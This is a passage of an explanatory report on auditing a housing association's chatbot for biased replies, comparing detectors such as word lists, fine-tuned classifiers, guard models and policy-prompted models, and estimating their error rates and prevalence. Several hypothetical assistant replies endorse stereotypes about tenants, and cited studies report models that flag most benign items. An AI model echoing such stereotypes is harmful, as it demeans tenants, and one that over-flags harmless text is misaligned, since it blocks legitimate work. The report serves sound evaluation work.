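The group is often unknown too, especially with a public chatbot, and it can be unclear whose group matters. If a white tenant complains about a Somali neighbour and the assistant agrees that "families like that are always noisy", the reply harms the neighbour, who isn't in the conversation. An audit that sorts replies by the tenant's group would count this reply under the wrong group.

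### Turning text into a yes or no

Endemann's workaround for AIF360, which is to score each text first, also works with Fairlearn and Aequitas. The prediction column can hold a classifier's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the reply offer the tenant a specific next step?" Bouchard and colleagues' LangFair includes comparisons of this type. If the team sorts texts by the group they are about, as in Oracle's toxicity metrics, it doesn't need to know who is reading.

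The classifier's mistakes can hide a real gap, even if it makes them equally often for both groups. Suppose 60% of the replies to group A and 45% of those to group B really offer a next step. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. The classifier recognises 80% of the replies that offer a next step and wrongly says yes to 20% of the others. The measured rates are then:

Group A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

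Group B: 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.47

The measured ratio is 0.84, which passes. When the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall minus false positive rate), here 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the true gap of 15 points shrinks to 9. If the error rates differ between groups, the classifier can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

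Even a perfect classifier would measure only what the question covers. The stereotyping reply about mould would count as a yes if it went on to offer an inspection on Tuesday. So would "Someone may call you at some point this month" if the classifier accepts vague promises. The association could ask more questions, such as ones about warmth, accuracy and stereotypes, but it can only count problems it has thought to ask about.

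A numerical score keeps more detail than a yes or no. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness as near-equal average scores from a reward model, a program that developers use in training to rate the quality of replies. But averages can also hide differences. If every reply to group A scores 0.7, while half of group B's replies score 0.9 and half score 0.5, the averages are equal even though many tenants in group B get poor replies. The scores also reflect the tastes of the people whose ratings trained the reward model.

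### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that better classifiers and more data on groups would not solve the problem, because group fairness doesn't extend to a model that anyone can use for anything.

Their main reason is that a fairness metric describes a system in a particular population. They cite a result by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might serve. For example, suppose the assistant misses 10% of heating failures and 40% of dangerous damp, whichever group the tenant belongs to. On an estate where both groups have the same mix of faults, their miss rates are equal. On another estate, 80% of group A's emergencies are heating failures and 20% are damp, while group B's proportions are the reverse. An audit there would show miss rates of 16% for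 group A and 34% for group B, a ratio above 2, even though the model hasn't changed.

A team can test a tool built for one city's courts on that city's population, but a general-purpose language model has no such target population, and a team can't construct one from its training text. Anthis and colleagues add that different uses require different treatment of the same attribute. A lender may need to ignore a person's sex, whereas a doctor may need to know it. Removing that information to make the model fair for lending could make it worse for medicine, and current methods can't reliably remove it for only one task.

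They also point out that a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. The association's urgent label could have equal miss rates across groups, and its booking program could offer everyone the same daytime slots. Group B's tenants would still wait longer for a repair if more of them can't be at home during the day.

The association doesn't need a model that is fair everywhere. Its urgent label uses a fixed prompt, has two possible outcomes, and applies to a known set of tenants whose emergencies engineers can confirm. The audit requires nothing more, even though a language model makes the decision. Anthis and colleagues concede that a language model can do such conventional tasks, but they object that people don't mainly use or advertise these models this way. They recommend evaluations tied to a specific context, and the audit of the urgent label is one. They also acknowledge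 that they didn't develop their claims mathematically and that how far a real system can partly satisfy fairness metrics remains an open question.

The reply seems right for the urgent label, and the impossibility argument seems right about what a vendor can promise. A vendor's statement that its model is fair can't replace the association's own audit, since the vendor hasn't tested the model on these tenants. The association's result also applies only to the conditions it tested, so it should repeat the audit if the vendor updates the model, someone rewrites the prompt, or the association takes over an estate with different faults.

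A fixed prompt doesn't solve the problem for the replies in the same way. The association can specify the task and the tenants, but the assistant can still write a sentence nobody anticipated, and finding it requires checking the text itself.

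## Choosing a detector that reads each generated text

Some detectors only search for forbidden phrases, while others are large language models that reason about a text before judging it. Detectors also differ in what they count as bias, so one that works well elsewhere could miss the mould reply.

### Word lists

The simplest detector searches each text for words or phrases on a list and flags any match. Dataiku's *Guardrails against risks from Generative AI and LLMs*, a guide to the company's data platform, lists such a filter for "forbidden terms". OxideShield's *BiasGuard* documents a filter for biased language such as "Too old to learn". The filter needs no machine learning and takes less than 5 milliseconds.

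Like the word lists used to audit corpora, a list containing that phrase would miss reworded bias and flag harmless sentences, such as "You're never too old to learn, and our free computer course starts on Monday". The association could still use a list for slurs, which should never appear in a reply. The check takes very little computation, and staff can immediately see which word caused a flag.

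### Small classifiers

Developers can build a classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on texts that people have labelled biased or unbiased. The classifier scores each new text, and the team chooses the score above which a text is flagged.

LLM Guard, a free toolkit from the security company Protect AI, includes a bias scanner of this type. *Bias Detection Scanner* uses a threshold of 0.5 in its example and lists English as the only supported language. On an ordinary Amazon cloud server, the scanner took an average of 58 ms per text, or 17 ms after conversion to ONNX, a format that can make models run faster. With a graphics processor, the converted model took less than 4 ms. The unconverted model averaged 95 ms on the same processor, but Protect AI ran each test only five times, so one slow start could explain the high average.

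This scanner runs a model called distilroberta-bias, which was trained on edits to English Wikipedia, according to valurank's *distilroberta-bias*. Hamzehei and Zarhesh explain in *Detecting Subjective Bias in Text Using the Wiki Neutrality Corpus* that the underlying collection pairs biased sentences with the neutral versions that replaced them. The scanner therefore learned mainly to recognise subjective wording, which a team could easily overlook. It might flag "Our brilliant repairs team will sort this out in no time" and pass the mould reply, which states a stereotype in flat, factual prose. The association should test both sentences before relying on the scanner. The model also accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 380 English words, so a longer letter would need splitting.

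### Guard models and their categories

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe under a list of harms. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small guard model, reads the user's message and the reply, labels each "safe" or "unsafe", and can name the categories violated. A guard model is convenient for a team that needs to check for threats, weapons, self-harm and hate, because one model can check for all of them at once.

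Developers place bias in very different parts of their category lists. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has a category called "Hate/Identity Hate", and Nemotron 3.5 uses the same list. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reproduces the definition from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guidelines, which covers more than the open hostility the name suggests. It includes prejudice towards protected groups but leaves out neutral statements about a group's identity. The mould reply should count under that definition.

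Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a much wider category. FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* lists bias, discrimination and stereotypes under "Unethical Acts", together with insults, defamation and extremism. The association couldn't tell from a flag in this category whether the assistant had stereotyped a tenant or insulted one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) criticises other guards for offering only two labels, since organisations differ in what they tolerate, and for being unable to check a reply until it is complete.

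Other guards treat bias separately. *Granite Guardian*, IBM's family of guard models, has a "social bias" criterion, defined as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. Version 4.1 came out in April 2026, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026). IBM recommends the main models for monitoring and spot checks, and suggests smaller ones where speed or cost matters more. The smaller model it gives as an example detects hate, abuse and profanity, so a team that switched to it for speed could lose the social-bias check. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Chinese text, divides discrimination into nine categories, including region, occupation and health. A landlord might want a category like region to catch remarks about "people from that estate".

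Some guards let the team write its own categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose operators can add or redefine categories while the system is running, and NVIDIA offers a 4-billion-parameter guard that applies a customer's own policy. Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria, but IBM says these require testing.

Published scores are little help in choosing a guard to detect bias. For instance, Nemotron 3.5 labelled 84% of the replies in the Aegis 2 benchmark correctly, but that figure combines all the harms on the list, so a guard could reach it while missing most stereotypes.

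### A general model with a written policy

A general language model can also act as a detector if the team gives it a written policy along with each text. Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains gender bias guardrail* describes a filter that prompts a model to look for stereotypes, unequal treatment, discriminatory language, gendered expectations and subtle remarks that reinforce stereotypes. The association could write a similar policy in an afternoon and change it whenever staff found a new problem.

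The wording of the policy can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge texts from five datasets with and without detailed rules. The rules raised its accuracy from 54% to 75% on a dataset of implicitly toxic text. On SBIC, a collection of social media posts, accuracy rose from 58% to 81%, mainly because GPT-4o wrongly flagged far fewer texts. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

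Under one of the rules, a text is unbiased if it mentions a stereotype in order to reject it. Majumdar and colleagues wrote a similar exception into the policy for their own tests, which also counts simplistic positive traits as bias. The association would need the provision on positive traits to catch "Your community is so good at looking after its own".

One such detector is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). OpenAI recommends this method when a harm is new or changing, when developers lack labelled examples, or when explanations matter more than speed. However, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* notes that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate.

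Fan and colleagues went further and trained a detector to reason with their rules. Their detector, BiasGuard, is unrelated to OxideShield's filter and starts from a 14-billion-parameter model. A larger model wrote step-by-step analyses of labelled texts, and BiasGuard learned to imitate them. BiasGuard then wrote several of its own analyses of each text, and further training favoured those that reached the correct label. This second stage raised its accuracy on the implicitly toxic texts from 66% to 81%.

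BiasGuard had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets, but one of those, RedditBias, was also the source of some of its training texts, and on another it beat GPT-4o with written rules by only 71.3% to 70.9%. On SBIC, BiasGuard reached 74%, while the larger model used to train it reached 94% when given the rules. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rules, which a team can give to almost any capable model.

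### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Running a large model on every reply is expensive, so some systems use it only to check what a small classifier flags. Dataiku's *Bias Detection* describes a guardrail in which a small model first checks the questions or responses. Dataiku warns that this model has a "significant false positive rate", and the team can have a larger language model confirm or reject each flag. The guardrail can then block the request, record the conversation for an audit, or ask the assistant to rewrite its answer. Dataiku labels the plugin "Not supported", so the association would need a plan for maintaining it before relying on it for a critical check.

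Suppose 1,000 of the association's 50,000 daily replies are biased, and the small classifier has the error rates that the staff panel found. It flags 800 biased replies and 2,450 unbiased ones. If the larger model confirms 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, 720 correct and 490 wrong flags remain:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Biased replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 800 | 2,450 | 200 |
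| With confirmation by a larger model | 720 | 490 | 280 |

Confirmation by the larger model removes four-fifths of the wrong flags but increases the number of missed replies from 200 to 280. The larger model never reads the 200 that the classifier missed, and it rejects 80 that the classifier had caught. A team that uses two stages should therefore set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag doubtful replies as well.

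The larger model reads only the 6.5% of replies that the classifier flags. If the classifier takes 17 ms and the larger model takes 600 ms, the average check takes about 56 ms, but checking a flagged reply takes 617 ms.

### A benchmark of twelve datasets

Majumdar and colleagues tested three of these options on the same texts: small classifiers, a guard model and general models with a written policy. They combined twelve datasets into a benchmark of 46,781 English texts covering nine attributes: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Some are hateful posts, some contain stereotypes, and others link men or women to particular jobs. The researchers used 53% of the data for training and as a source of examples for prompts, and kept the rest for testing.

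Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector in the staff panel's test had a recall of 80% but a precision of only 25%, so its F1 is about 0.38, or 38 on the 0-to-100 scale that Majumdar and colleagues use.

F1 also depends on how common biased texts are. About 70% of the benchmark's texts are biased, so a program that flagged every text would have 70% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 82. If 2% of the association's replies are biased, the same program would have an F1 of about 4 on those replies.

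| Detector | F1 | False positive rate | Miss rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no examples | 69 | 18.4% | 44.0% | 305 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, ten examples | 75 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 ms |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 83 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 545 ms |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 89 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 ms |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 92 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 94 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 ms |

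Llama Guard 3 and Llama-3.1-70B are Meta's guard model and general model, respectively. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are much smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers, giving more weight to rare groups and labels. The large models ran through an online service and the small ones on a single graphics processor, so the times are only roughly comparable.

Without examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 only one point above that of a program that flags everything. With ten examples, it missed fewer biased texts but still flagged more than half of the unbiased ones. Examples helped Llama Guard when a search picked the labelled texts most similar to the one under review. With ten randomly chosen examples, it missed 49% of biased texts, more than with none. To get the full benefit of prompting, a team may therefore need a labelled collection too.

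DeBERTa-v2-XL was the most accurate detector, but its false positive rate would give the association about 11,000 wrong flags a day. The weights contributed to this by raising its false positive rate from 20.3% to 22.5%, though they also reduced its miss rate from 7.5% to 4.7%. With the weights, the false positive rate of GPT-2-large, another small model, rose from 29.5% to 55%.

### Hate speech and stereotypes

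Llama Guard's average hides a sharp difference between kinds of bias. The table gives F1 on five of the datasets, with ten examples for the two prompted models:

| Dataset | Contents | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful and ordinary posts | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written toxic and harmless statements | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes and their opposites | 36 | 76 | 77 |
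| BBQ | Short stories with a stereotyped or unstereotyped answer | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Sentences about gender and jobs | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama Guard did about as well as the others on hateful posts, but it found very few of the biased texts in BBQ. A typical example describes two guests at a party and concludes that the Muslim one probably harassed a woman. Like the mould reply, the text contains no slur or threat. A good score on hate speech is therefore weak evidence that a guard will catch the bias a housing assistant is most likely to produce.

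The fine-tuned classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on other texts from the same twelve datasets. Majumdar and colleagues removed 3,657 near-duplicates, but many sentences in a dataset such as BEC-Pro still follow the same templates, so a perfect score there may only show that a classifier has learned the templates. Fan and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ToxiGen and found that its accuracy was 90% on ToxiGen but between 41% and 60% on the other four datasets. The association's replies resemble none of these datasets, so the association would need to fine-tune a classifier on its own replies or at least test one on them.

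Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. Majumdar and colleagues label a text unbiased if it contradicts a stereotype, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man. He is a legal citizen." A tenant who received a similar remark might well be insulted, but a classifier trained on these labels would learn to label it unbiased.

The models are old by now. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa are older. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the large models or ask them to reason before answering. A current model with a good written policy may do much better than Llama-3.1-70B did, so the association shouldn't assume that a small classifier will still perform better.

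### Gaps between attributes

A detector can miss more of the bias against some groups than against others. Majumdar and colleagues measured this by computing a miss rate for each attribute and subtracting the lowest from the highest. Flagging a text but naming the wrong attribute also counted as a miss. The gap was 21 percentage points for DeBERTa-v2-XL, 27 for Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples, and 76 for Llama Guard with ten examples. Adding the examples reduced Llama Guard's overall miss rate but widened its gap, which was 51 points without them.

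Detection was consistently weak for nationality and physical appearance. If group B were mostly recent migrants, the association might see few flags about them and wrongly conclude that group B was getting better replies.

About 12% of the biased texts target more than one attribute. The assistant might write, "Women in your community usually leave repairs to their husbands, so please ask him to ring us." DeBERTa-v2-XL's miss rates on texts that target both gender and race differed by up to 31 points from its miss rates on texts that target only one of the two. For gender and sexual orientation, the gap was 28 points. Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples had smaller gaps of 9 and 16 points, even though its overall F1 was lower. A team that expects many replies that target more than one attribute shouldn't choose a detector by its average score.

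The benchmark can't show whether a detector treats, say, women and men differently, because it groups all texts about gender together. It also covers only English, mostly from the Global North, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to dialects such as African American English.

### Bias in longer conversations

The assistant may give a tenant a biased reply only after several messages. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested six models in conversations of up to ten turns, starting from 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini played the user, first asking a question related to the stereotype without stating it openly, then basing each further question on the conversation so far. It also judged the answers, counting an answer as biased if it stated, justified or normalised a stereotype.

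Between 9% and 26% of conversations contained a biased answer within five turns, depending on the model and the instructions for the simulated user. When the conversations continued to ten turns, another 8% to 11% had their first biased answer after turn five. A test that stopped after one or two questions would have missed many of these cases.

Hida and colleagues then applied ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google released in 2024, to the finished conversations. It scored every question and answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a conversation as blocked from the point where a score first reached 0.5. On FairMT-Bench, an earlier test with scripted questions, the guard had blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. It blocked fewer of the new conversations, and some of the ones it didn't block contained biased answers.

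People could disagree about whether all of these answers were biased. In one conversation, the user asks whether it is valid to feel that children are more trouble than they're worth. The model answers that this is a valid concern and lists reasons such as cost and stress. GPT-4o-mini and most of the human readers labelled the answer biased, but many parents might not. Three of the paper's authors labelled 125 answers, and their majority label matched GPT-4o-mini's on 79% of them. Since most answers were unbiased, some of those matches would have occurred by chance.

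The result also comes from one guard, ShieldGemma, at one threshold. A newer guard might catch more, since ShieldGemma correctly classified only 27% of the implicitly toxic texts in Fan and colleagues' tests.

The dispute over the answer about children does show why a detector needs the question as well as the reply. Suppose a tenant writes, "It's always the young mums on benefits who leave rubbish in the stairwell, isn't it?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's often the case. We'll have it cleaned on Monday." The reply doesn't look biased on its own, because the stereotype it agrees with is in the tenant's message. The association should therefore choose a detector that reads both, as Nemotron 3.5 does, or include the tenant's message in the prompt of a general model.

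### The options compared

The association has no labelled replies yet, so it could start by giving a general model a written policy and running it on logged replies. Staff would check a sample of the model's verdicts, including some replies it had passed. Once they had labelled enough replies, the association could fine-tune a small classifier to read every reply and keep the general model to confirm the classifier's flags. Either way, it would need a separate set of labelled replies for testing.

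| Option | Time per text | Running cost | Biases covered | Labelled data needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Under 5 ms | Almost none | Slurs and fixed phrases | None |
| Small classifier | About 4 to 100 ms | Low | Whatever its training labels cover, which may be only subjective wording | Usually thousands of texts, or none if a ready-made classifier fits |
| Guard model | About 300 to 370 ms for Llama Guard 3 8B | Medium | Hate speech most reliably; stereotypes vary by model | None for built-in categories |
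| General model with a written policy | About 550 to 630 ms for models of around 70 billion parameters; longer with reasoning | High | Whatever the policy describes, including subtle stereotypes | None, though similar labelled examples can help |
| Small classifier, with a larger model to confirm flags | The classifier's time for most texts; both times for flagged ones | Low to medium, depending on the number of flags | Only what the classifier flags first | Same as for the small classifier |

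## Measuring the detector's own errors

A detector's published error rates are measured on other people's texts. The association has to ask people to read some of its own replies, then compare their verdicts with the detector's, to learn how often the detector is wrong about those replies.

### Labelling a sample of real replies

Suppose the detector flags 3,250 of one day's 50,000 replies. The association randomly picks 400 of the flagged replies and 1,600 of the other 46,750. It needs both samples to find false alarms among the flagged replies and missed bias among the rest. Three people read each sampled reply without knowing whether the detector flagged it, and the majority decides whether it is biased. They judge 100 of the 400 flagged replies and 8 of the 1,600 unflagged ones to be biased.

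The association can't compute error rates directly from these counts, because it sampled one in eight flagged replies but only one in 29 unflagged ones. It first has to scale the counts up to the full day:

| | Replies read | Judged biased | Biased, whole day | Unbiased, whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 812 | 2,438 |
| Not flagged | 1,600 | 8 | 234 | 46,516 |

The estimated miss rate is 234 / (812 + 234), or 22%, and the estimated false positive rate is 2,438 / (2,438 + 46,516), or 5%. Without the scaling, the estimates would have been 7% and 16%.

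The false positive rate is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of about 4.7% to 5.3%. The miss rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 37%, because the estimate depends on only eight missed replies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest finds more of these rare cases. Pinterest samples items with high risk scores more often, then corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A reply with four times the usual chance would count a quarter as much. Even the lowest-scoring items keep some chance of selection, since a detector's worst misses may be among them.

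The results should also include the readers' disagreements. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences as harmful. The students agreed on 85% of them, but both wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The association could also report precision as a range. If all three readers called 60 of the 400 flagged replies biased, at least two called 100 biased, and at least one called 150 biased, precision would range from 15% to 38%, with 25% by majority vote.

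Some apparent errors by the detector may really be errors by the readers. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark texts its guard model wrongly flagged had debatable "safe" labels. But rereading only the false alarms can only lower the false positive rate, so the association should also reread some of the replies on which the panel and the detector agreed.

Small samples can make a detector look perfect. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared Llama Guard 3's verdicts on 400 responses with those of one graduate student. The guard's precision was 50% on one set of stereotype prompts and 100% on another. For the second set, the standard formula gave an interval of 100% to 100%, even though 80 responses can't rule out mistakes. A safer rule of thumb is that if n flags contain no mistakes, the true share of wrong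 flags could still be as high as 3/n, or 10% for 30 flags.

### Precision when biased replies are rare

Even a detector that misses little can be wrong about nearly everything it flags:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 250 of the association's 50,000 replies (0.5%) are biased. The most accurate classifier in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark had a miss rate of 4.7% and a false positive rate of 22.5%. At those rates, it would flag about 238 biased replies and 11,200 unbiased ones, so its precision would be 2%. If a second model then kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 214 true and 560 false flags would remain, raising precision to 28%.

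| Share of replies that are biased | Precision of the classifier | Precision with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 28% |
| 2% | 8% | 61% |
| 10% | 32% | 89% |
| 70%, as in the benchmark | 91% | 99% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a vendor's precision figure means little unless the vendor also reports the share of biased texts in its test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes this argument about datasets built with automatic detectors, using the example of a detector applied to three sets of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10% were genuine. Teams rarely know their exact prevalence, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences, as the table does.

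The assumption that the second model keeps only 5% of the false flags may be optimistic. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) built a small social-bias detector at IBM and tested it on hate speech and on replies that argued against it. The detector flagged 82% of the harmless replies because it did not reliably distinguish mentioning a stereotype from endorsing one. Adding a second model trained on this distinction cut the false positive rate to 33% but raised the miss rate from 5% to 8%. The second model therefore kept about 40% of the false flags and 96% of the true ones. At those rates, the association's precision would be 5% instead of 28%. But both models were small, and every harmless text in the test was of the kind the first model tended to misclassify.

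The 22.5% may be too pessimistic for similar reasons. *Evaluating Deception* warns that deliberately difficult harmless cases can make a detector look worse than it would on typical traffic. Many of the unbiased texts in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark mention a group or contradict a stereotype, whereas most of the association's replies are about plumbers and appointment times. Suppose only 5% of its unbiased replies mention a group, and the classifier wrongly flags 22.5% of those but 0.2% of the others. The overall false positive rate would then be 1.3%, and the classifier's precision 27%, even without a second model. The association can find out which false positive rate is more accurate only by labelling its own replies.

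### Models that flag too much or too little

General language models differ widely in the mistakes they make. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six of them about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and asked whether to flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign ones but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Their accuracies of 54% and 68% don't show that they fail in opposite ways.

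The models in the main comparison date from 2024, and newer ones may be more balanced. GPT-5.4-mini, which Hu included for reference, flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. On average, dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2 ranks best when harmful content is rare, because most of the possible mistakes are then false alarms. That seems a poor reason for the association to choose it. Of 250 biased replies a day, OLMo-2 would catch about 115, and it would wrongly flag about 4,900 harmless ones. If the association counted both kinds of mistake equally, it would do better with no detector. OLMo-2 would be worth running only if missing a biased reply were more than 42 times as bad as flagging a harmless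 one.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters of the two answer options, "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2 changed from mostly missing harm to mostly raising false alarms on two of the three benchmarks. If the association edits its written policy, even slightly, it should measure the error rates again.

All six general models were overconfident, which is a problem for a team that uses a model's confidence to decide which doubtful cases to send to people. Hu largely corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted on labelled examples. The correction made the average gap between confidence and accuracy 2.8 to 6 times smaller, but it didn't change any verdicts or how the model ranked items by confidence.

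Having people review the items on which a model is least confident helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. When people took over the least confident half, the error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the remaining half for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2, so OLMo-2 was confident in many of its mistakes. The association can't read the 25,000 replies a day that would require, and reviewing fewer would help less. When people reviewed a fifth of the items, Gemma's error rate on the rest was 13%.

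### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The association may want to know how many of its replies are biased without labelling thousands of them. The flag rate alone doesn't answer this because it includes false alarms:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

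Suppose the classifier from the benchmark flags 23% of the association's replies. With a recall of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 22.5%, the estimated prevalence is (23 − 22.5) / (95.3 − 22.5), or about 0.7%. If the false positive rate is really 22%, the estimate doubles to 1.4%, and if it is 23%, the estimate is zero. The estimate is this sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate because nearly all of the flags are false alarms.

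*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty about the detector's error rates. If the association had estimated the 22.5% false positive rate from 1,000 unbiased replies, the margin of error on prevalence would be about ±3.5 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. To know the false positive rate to within half a percentage point, it would need to label about 27,000 unbiased replies.

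The association would do better to ignore the detector and have people read 1,000 random replies. If they found seven biased ones, the interval for the prevalence would be about 0.3% to 1.4%. For the same number of labels, the correction is more precise than direct reading only if the false positive rate is well below the prevalence. But with the correction, the association can measure the detector's error rates once and then use them to correct every day's flag rate, as long as the detector and the kinds of replies stay the same.

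When biased texts are rare, errors in recall matter much less for this estimate. If recall were 90% instead of 95.3%, the 0.7% would barely change. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining effort to label whichever kind of text contributes more uncertainty. The association would label mostly unbiased replies, although it would still need biased ones to measure the miss rate.

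Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate but applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the association's example, the false positive rate is 98% of the flag rate.

The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when a detector can barely tell biased texts from unbiased ones, meaning its recall is close to its false positive rate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 22.5%, the denominator is only 0.075, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about 13.

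A low flag rate can also result from a detector's low recall. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked conversations with automated transaction agents found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can estimate prevalence from zero flags. If the association's detector flagged nothing for a week, staff would still need to read some of the unflagged replies.

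### A gap that the detector creates

Comparing flag rates between groups seems like an easy way to find out whether one group gets more biased replies. But suppose 1% of the replies to each group are biased and the detector catches 90% of them in both groups. Its false positive rate is 5% for replies to group A and 10% for replies to group B:

Group A: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.9%

Group B: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.8%

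The association would conclude that group B gets nearly twice as many biased replies, although the assistant treats both groups the same. This could happen if the detector takes mentions of group B's religion as a sign of bias.

Detector errors can also hide a real difference between groups. If 3% of group B's replies are biased but the detector catches only 30% of them, and its false positive rate is 5% for both groups, it flags 5.8% of group B's replies and 5.9% of group A's. The flag rates are nearly equal even though biased replies are three times as common in group B.

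The association can apply the prevalence correction to each group if it uses that group's own error rates. In the first example, the correct rates give a prevalence of 1% for both groups. The average false positive rate over all 50,000 replies is 6%, and using it for both groups would give a prevalence of about −0.2% for group A and 5.7% for group B. Correcting with average error rates can therefore make a false gap look larger than it does in the raw flag rates.

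### Errors on dialect and on mentions of identity

Unequal error rates are a long-standing problem in related detectors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises an influential study by Sap and colleagues (2019), who trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was in the labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers told them its likely dialect.

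More recent tests show the same problem. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in five dialects of English. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was about the same for Indian English as for standard American English, and lower for Jamaican English.

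To test whether unusual spelling caused the extra flags, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos didn't account for the increase, which suggests that the filter responds to the dialect itself. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed harmful prompts. It caught 30% of them in standard English, about 3 percentage points less in African American English, and nearly 5 points less in Jamaican English.

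These percentages come from machine-written image prompts, so they don't carry over to a landlord's replies. The assistant also writes mostly in standard English, so dialect matters more if the detector also reads the tenant's message. Reward models, which rate the quality of replies, have a similar weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences on texts converted by rules to African American English.

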